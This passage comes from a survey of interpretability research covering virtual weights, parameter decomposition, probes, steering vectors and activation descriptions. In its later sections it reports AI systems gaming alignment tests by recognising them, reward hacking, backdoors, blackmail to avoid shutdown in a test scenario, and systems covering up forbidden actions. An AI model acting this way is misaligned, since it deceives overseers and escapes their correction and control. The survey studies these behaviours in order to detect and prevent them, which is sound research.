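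These proofs cover the full model on every input, unlike Hadad and colleagues' proofs about circuits, which cover small regions around a few images. But they have only been done for models with around 8,000 parameters. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token prompts, which is too many to run, and the leftover errors could build up over many more layers.

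### Virtual weights and interference

Some researchers have used virtual weights, the fixed direct connections between features, to look for a description of language models that holds for every input. Many of these weights don't correspond to anything useful the network has learned, so a table of all of them may not be the complete account we want.

This happens even in the tiny pentagon network, which had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. It uses the same ten weights for both steps. Multiplying them out gives 25 virtual weights, one for each pair of input and output features. Each feature should affect only itself, so the five weights that connect a feature to itself should be 1, and they are. The other 20 should be zero, but the ten between features at neighbouring corners are 0.31 and the ten between features at corners further apart are −0.81, because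 five features have to share two numbers.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider two ways of defining interference weights. One is to compare each virtual weight with the weight the network would have if it had enough room for every feature. The other is to remove the weight and count it as interference if the loss doesn't rise.

In simple toy models, useful weights and interference weights are easy to tell apart. When the researchers trained the same model twice, only the useful weights came out similar both times. In a more realistic toy model, many interference weights were as large as useful ones, so keeping only the large weights would not separate the two. Testing each weight separately is also impractical in a big model, since the 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder make up to 900 trillion pairs.

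Olah, Turner and Conerly describe their note as very preliminary, but they think interference may be the main obstacle to explaining a model globally. They say attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time, were largely a way to avoid it. Interference would remain even if every feature were perfectly readable, because it comes from the connections between features.

### A one-layer language model

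In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic looked for interference in a real but very small language model. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. The model has no layer normalisation, so these weights reproduce it exactly once the transcoder's error is added back.

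This produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. The count grows because every pair of endpoints now has its own weight. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, so the direct path from input to output alone has 5,120 × 4,096, or about 21 million, virtual weights.

In one of their examples, the model is given "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", and correctly predicts "E". None of the three paths to the output scores "E" highest. The direct path's top token is " Mrs", the attention path's is "ely" and the MLP path's is "ATION". "E" wins because it gets a fairly high score from all three. If each path gave "E" 3 points and its own top token 4, "E" would total 9, and each of the other tokens would need at least 5 more points from the remaining two paths to match it.

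The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" points to "utions" rather than "E", though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse, so someone who read the weights in order of size would start with a useless connection.

Turner and colleagues therefore gave each weight two other scores. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when they remove it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths nearly always outweigh it. Among the weights from "IN", the one to "E" is the second most effective, after the one to "T".

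Even weights that look meaningful can mislead when we read them one at a time. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. A second set of position weights, which reach the feature through attention, almost exactly cancels the first. Negative weights from other kinds of blank space matter much more, because they stop the feature from firing on those kinds.

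Removing the least effective 70% of the 331 million virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. (A rise of 0.1 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability.) But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times as many parameters as the model had originally. Cutting the virtual weights to about the original parameter count made the model's predictions much worse.

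A better way of choosing what to remove probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% had a positive average helpfulness, and tens of percent still passed a stricter statistical test. Keeping only 90% of the total measured helpfulness would still take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, nearly three times the original number of parameters. This estimate is optimistic because it adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage.

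Turner and colleagues suspect that descriptions of a whole network are so long because of the units they use. Suppose 500 tokens end words and 500 others begin them, and the model has learned that an ending is followed by a beginning. Describing this rule token by token takes 500 × 500 = 250,000 weights. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes about 1,000 weights to assign the tokens to units, and one more to connect the units. The model could therefore have a fairly short description that nobody has found. But the most thorough description so far of even a one-layer language model is much longer than the model itself.

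### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for better units in the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. Here is a made-up matrix split in this way:

```
 3   1         2   2         1  -1
 4  -2    =    1   1    +    3  -3
```

The first component adds the two inputs together and writes the result along (2, 1). The second takes the difference between the inputs and writes it along (1, 3). On the input (2, 2), the difference is 0, so the second component adds nothing and the output is 4 × (2, 1) = (8, 4). On the input (1, −1), the sum is 0, so only the second component contributes to the output. These two roles are not apparent from the four numbers in the original matrix.

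Any matrix can be split in many ways, so training has to favour a useful one. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study from Goodfire, list four aims:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- On that input, we can remove the other components in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
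- Each component is as simple as possible.

The third aim is stricter than the usual ablation test, which removes everything outside a circuit at once, because it also covers removing only some of those components. Suppose two components add 5 and −5 to the same score. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so both count as needed. Without this rule, a decomposition could use a separate component for each training input and mark all the others as unneeded. It would match the network's output on every training input without explaining how the network works.

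The first version of the method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, came out in 2025. Each of its components could span all the network's weights, so storing one took as much memory as the whole network. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which came out later that year, used the simpler kind of component shown above and tested removing random combinations of components. Researchers tried both methods mainly on toy models, although another team applied the second to one layer of GPT-2 small. Braun and colleagues' version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), also searches during training for the removals that do the most damage.

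Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 active components, but left out the matrices that convert tokens to embeddings and the final vector to logits. The model needed an average of 205 of these components per token. When the researchers made more components available, the number in use stayed about the same. By contrast, as transcoders got larger, they split features into ever narrower ones.

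The components also helped explain attention, which neuron circuits and transcoders leave largely unexplained. In the second layer, one component of the query weights and one of the key weights are active on nearly every token. Together they make several heads attend to recent tokens. Studying each head separately would have revealed only part of this mechanism.

### What the decomposition loses

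The full set of components reproduces the model well, with a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.71 for the original. But the method is meant to need only a few components on each token, and with only those, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training compute, so by this measure the few components miss much of what the model learned later.

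Removing certain combinations of the components that the method marks as irrelevant can also change the model's predictions a great deal. Braun and colleagues searched for the most damaging combinations and measured how far the predictions moved. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160 steps, when the output had almost nothing in common with the original.

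For example, in the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 59% after "lost". In the ordinary test, which removes all the other components together, keeping just six components raises this to 90%. These six give a simple explanation, in which one path carries the information that a princess is female and the other uses "lost" to predict a pronoun. But when a search chose which of the other components to remove, the probability fell below 0.05%. A more reliable explanation needed 150 components, and even then the most damaging removals lowered the probability to 44%.

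It isn't clear that an explanation should hold for every possible removal, though. Removing parts selectively can upset the balance among interference weights that normally cancel out, which would make unimportant parts look important. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this and don't know how strict the test should be. They suggest considering which removals researchers are likely to make in practice.

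A network's weights also may not be a sum of separate mechanisms. Olah, Turner and Conerly give the example of two features that a network must double. If the two never occur together, the network can store one as positive values and the other as negative values of the same number. A single weight of 2 then doubles both. If each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the components would add up to 4 instead of 2. We could treat the shared weight as one component here, but other arrangements share weights only partly, and it is less obvious how to divide those.

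Even a perfect list of components would not fully explain the network. It would show which parts of the weights matter on an input, but not how they interact inside the neurons' non-linear functions. Braun and colleagues say they have not yet explained the network's computation. They used one component to edit the model by hand so that its emoticons would end in "o", like a surprised face. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects.

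### How large a network does each approach cover?

The four main studies here cover networks of very different sizes:

| Approach | Size of network | Inputs covered | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric account of addition | About 0.2 million parameters | All 12,769 | How the MLP block computes the cosines and sines |
| Compact proofs | About 8,000 parameters | All 16.8 million | Enough to lower the guarantee from 99.9% to 95% or 70% |
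| Virtual weights | 2.9 million parameters | A large sample of text | What tens of millions of helpful weights do together |
| Parameter decomposition | 67 million parameters | A sample of text | Much of the model's later learning, and how components interact |

Only the first two approaches cover every input, which is feasible because their tasks have so few inputs. The language-model studies rely on samples of text, and both of their models are small. Qwen3-32B, in which Cammarata found most neurons readable, has nearly 500 times as many parameters as the larger of the two.

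## What does each approach show that the other cannot?

Nobody can yet explain a full-sized language model part by part, so researchers also test what the whole model does, or read and change its activations without working out which parts produced them.

### Testing what the model does

In behavioural testing, researchers run the model on chosen inputs and score its outputs. The score reflects the whole calculation, including everything a circuit would leave out, and is the most direct measure of what people usually care about.

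However, the score applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Suppose a model misbehaves on 0.3% of one kind of request. A test of 1,000 such requests has about a 5% chance of finding no failures (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), yet over a million of them the model would misbehave about 3,000 times. Rare triggers, like the date that made some models write insecure code, are even harder to find by testing. A good score also doesn't show why the model behaved well. The model may behave well only when it can detect a test.

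### Reading activations with a probe

A probe takes the activations at one layer, h, and computes

score = w · h + b

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. If w is (1.5, −1) and b is −1, activations of (2, 1) give 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which means "yes". Activations of (1, 1) give −0.5, which means "no".

Probes take little extra compute to run because the model computes the activations anyway. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. These probes work in real time and on a large scale.

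A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Probes can succeed on networks with random weights. To train a probe, researchers also have to know what they are looking for and have good examples of it. A lie detector trained on models that openly write "I should lie now" might do well in testing but miss more careful deception.

### Steering with a difference of activations

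Steering changes the activations and looks at what happens to the output. One simple method uses two prompts that differ in the property of interest:

steering vector v = activations on prompt 1 − activations on prompt 2

new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. Suppose a prompt that looks like a test gives (3, 1, 2) and an ordinary one gives (1, 1, 1). The vector is (2, 0, 1), and subtracting it from (4, 5, 2) gives (2, 5, 1). If the first number tracks whether the prompt looks like a test and the third tracks how formal it is, the subtraction changes both. Averaging over many pairs of prompts removes accidental differences, but not those that always accompany the property.

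Steering gives causal evidence that a probe can't, because it shows that changing activations along this direction alters the output. It doesn't show which later parts of the model respond to the change, or whether the model normally relies on this direction.

A direction that is useful for detecting something may be useless for controlling it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger turns on, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to make a backdoor probe. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

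### Describing activations in words

A probe returns a number or a single word. *LatentQA* introduced a more flexible kind, a second language model trained to answer open-ended questions about activations. Training examples are hard to find because nobody can look up what an activation represents.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for correct descriptions by training two copies of the model together. The "verbaliser" receives an activation from one layer and describes it in words. The "reconstructor" sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a closer match. The score is

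fraction of variance explained = 1 − reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation

The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions miss 20% to 40% of the variation.

In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A person might not have thought to train a probe for the user's native language.

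The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king the passage never mentions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true statements, so a description can help the reconstructor and still mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes, and trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions for neighbouring words.

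The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matter to the model's output. For a couplet that Opus 4.6 would normally end with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and turned the edit into a steering vector. Steering with it worked about half the time, although some of the new lines were odd. A description of one layer doesn't explain how earlier layers produced the activation or what later layers do with it.

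### Can neurons replace trained detectors?

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all need training or chosen examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) tested whether a model's own neurons could do the same jobs. Because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, it works like a steering vector that turns on in certain contexts.

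A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words they promoted. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons therefore look most useful when there are no labelled examples yet.

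Shone and Dunlap also compared models neuron by neuron before and after further training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They then tested "unlearning" methods, which aim to remove hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity, and found that most seem to hide the knowledge instead. An exam score alone can't show whether knowledge has been hidden or removed, because the model may get the question wrong in either case.

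### The methods side by side

| Approach | What it studies | Question it answers | Evidence | Scope | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Outputs | What does the model do? | Scores on chosen inputs | The whole model, on similar inputs | Running the model | Misses rare triggers, or the model recognises the test |
| Probe | Activations | Is this information present? | Accuracy on labelled examples | One property | Labelled examples and a small classifier | Finds information the model doesn't use |
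| Steering | Activations | Does this direction affect the output? | Outputs before and after the change | One direction, on the prompts tested | As little as one pair of prompts, plus test runs | Mistakes a side effect for the intended one |
| Description in words | Activations | What might this activation represent? | How well the text allows reconstruction | Potentially any topic, at one layer | Training two copies of the model | Invents details |
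| Circuit analysis | Some parts and connections | How does the model produce this behaviour? | Ablation, patching and predictions | One behaviour or prompt | A few runs to many thousands, plus interpretation | Gets the output right with the wrong mechanism |
| Complete account | Every part | How does the network do everything it does? | Reconstruction, or proof over all inputs | Every behaviour | So high that only tiny networks come close | Is too long to read, or leaves much unexplained |

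### Can a model recognise a test?

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

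This experiment showed that the 0% rate depended on a state inside the model that researchers could change, which ordinary testing had not shown. The model would not necessarily misbehave 8% of the time in real use, because the subtraction only partly removed its awareness of the test and might have changed other things too.

Suppose the vector is the sum of 0.8 times a "this is a test" direction and 0.6 times a "this would cause harm" direction. Subtracting five times the vector lowers the activation along the first direction by 4 and along the second by 3. The model might then misbehave because it no longer recognises the test, or because it no longer recognises the harm. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call checking for such side effects a core difficulty.

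A circuit could help separate these explanations. Tracing it backwards would show which details of the prompt the model treats as signs of a test. Researchers could remove those details and check whether this had a similar effect to steering. Tracing the circuit forwards would show which later parts of the model use the information. Researchers could then use path patching to weaken the "test" signal only where it reaches those parts, without changing the model's recognition of harm.

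In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner show why these later connections matter. They studied two features in one model that both respond to the word "green" and promote words related to green. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed its answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not. The second feature mostly feeds later features for colour codes. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

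They then tried ten groups of three to five similar features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the one in each group that would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.446 when given what activated each feature and which words it promoted. Adding information about later connections improved the score to 0.355, which is still poor.

The same researchers studied a test in which an AI system can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses. When the researchers strengthened several features related to desperation, only one made the model blackmail. That feature's connections to later parts of the model suggested acting on desperation, while the other features were connected to talking about it. This shows that strengthening the feature can cause blackmail, but the feature may not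 be what causes blackmail when researchers don't intervene.

Descriptions in words offer another check on test recognition. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study, the descriptions mentioned test recognition more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. We would expect this pattern if the descriptions were right. But nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so the researchers had no correct answers to compare the descriptions with.

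### Could claims about circuits add up?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could break down claims about a model into claims about its circuits. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) still described resolving superposition as groundwork, with scaling as a further challenge. Whether the hope is realistic depends on the kind of claim. One well-tested circuit may be enough to show that a model can work out which state a city is in and then recall that state's capital. But to show that a model never helps anyone write malware, we would need to know about all its circuits and every input.

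The number of behaviours is the most obvious obstacle. Even if AI agents did most of the work, they would need a complete list of behaviours, and nobody has one. Elhage and colleagues, quoted by testingthewaters, noted in 2021 that people routinely discover new capabilities in large models years after training.

Circuits for different tasks also share many parts, so we can't simply combine separate descriptions of them. This would be less of a problem if a shared part did the same job in every circuit, because researchers could describe it once. Tigges and colleagues found some evidence of this, since most of the neurons they studied had one dominant role.

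Interactions between circuits are harder to deal with. Suppose one circuit adds 3 points towards answering a question, and another adds 4 points towards refusing if the question mentions a weapon. Researchers test each circuit on its own set of prompts and describe both correctly. For a question that activates both, adding the scores predicts a refusal. But if the first circuit also draws attention away from the word for the weapon, the second might contribute only 1 point, and the model would answer, which neither set of tests would have revealed. Other parts of the model may also compensate when a circuit is damaged, and interference weights can suggest connections that do nothing useful.

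An explanation can sometimes hold beyond the inputs researchers used to find it. For example, researchers could use their explanation of the bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict mistakes on unfamiliar code. But even if a mechanism still works in a new setting, parts of the model that were inactive before may counteract it.

A commenter on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) raised the possibility that researchers might divide all the relevant inputs into small regions and explain the model in each one, yet find no explanation that covers them all. These separate explanations could still be useful if we knew which region each new input belonged to and the regions left no gaps. Otherwise, we might apply an explanation that is correct for one region to an input outside that region.

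It is hardest to show that something is absent. One example is enough to show that a model can deceive people, but failing to find a circuit for deception may only mean that the search missed it. Another commenter on the same post argues that to answer any question about a model with full reliability, researchers must rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would change the answer. They could look up details as needed, but would still have to know that nothing relevant was missing.

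The commenter doubts that anyone can meet this standard for a large model. Backup heads and negative heads make even approximate arguments difficult in practice. The proofs for tiny networks show that absence can sometimes be proved, though so far this has required understanding a lot about the network first.

### Where should researchers put their effort?

In response to these difficulties, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls "pragmatic interpretability", as Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in December 2025. They want their work to contribute to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and to produce benefits within about ten years.

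They were disappointed with progress towards complete explanations, including their own progress. They now care about behaviours that involve large models, long written reasoning and tool use, and most existing methods struggle with these. Meanwhile, partial understanding had already proved useful, as with Sonnet 4.5.

Their experience with sparse autoencoders also convinced them that it is easy to mistake better scores for progress. They spent much of 2024 on these tools and reduced the reconstruction error, but couldn't tell what a given error meant for understanding a model. They learned more by trying the tools on practical tasks. The team had hoped that classifiers built from learned features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. However, the features were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

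Nanda, Engels and colleagues now recommend choosing a "proxy task", a test on today's models that stands in for the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first. In one such task, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another group tries to discover it. The team thinks ambitious research should continue as one bet among several, and would judge it by its results on such tasks.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can rarely foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin as examples. This is a fair objection to requiring a practical plan in advance, but it doesn't help us choose which unplanned research to support. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the more specific example of induction heads, whose discovery unexpectedly helped people design better state space models,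 an alternative to transformers.

Leo Gao, first author on the study that trained sparse transformers, defended the goal of full understanding the same month, speaking personally and not for OpenAI's team. Gao compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows much more at once and often reveals that the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Full understanding would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be either cooperating or pretending to.

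Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. If we know why a safety method works, we have a better idea of when it will stop working. A commenter adds that training a model against an internal warning signal may teach it to hide that signal, and thinks deeper understanding might be more robust to this.

Gao rejects the criticism that ambitious research has no good measure of success, arguing that its measures are demanding enough to be useful. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, but Gao points to progress on weaker ones. The Mary and John circuit used 26 whole heads, each with 64 channels, while some circuits in sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the sparse models were built to be readable. Gao's nearer goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's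 first GPT model, and Gao accepts that full understanding of neural networks may be impossible.

The two sides disagree more about how to judge experiments than about which ones are worth running. Nanda, Engels and colleagues want evidence that an explanation helps with a task, while Gao wants stricter tests of whether the explanation is true. A steering vector can help with a task even if no one knows why it works, and an explanation of how a model matches brackets can be true without making any model safer.

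Gao's post cited Anthropic's circuit tracing as another promising route to full understanding. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into readable components and describing how they interact, but now gives more attention to safety work that could have an effect immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of detail.

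Lindsey's reasons come largely from newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. People who read only a model's text may therefore miss more problems, so monitoring activations is more urgent. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

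Cammarata is more hopeful about studying the parts, and suggests having AI agents run many experiments on a network's neurons. But even readable neurons can interact in ways that nobody has tested.
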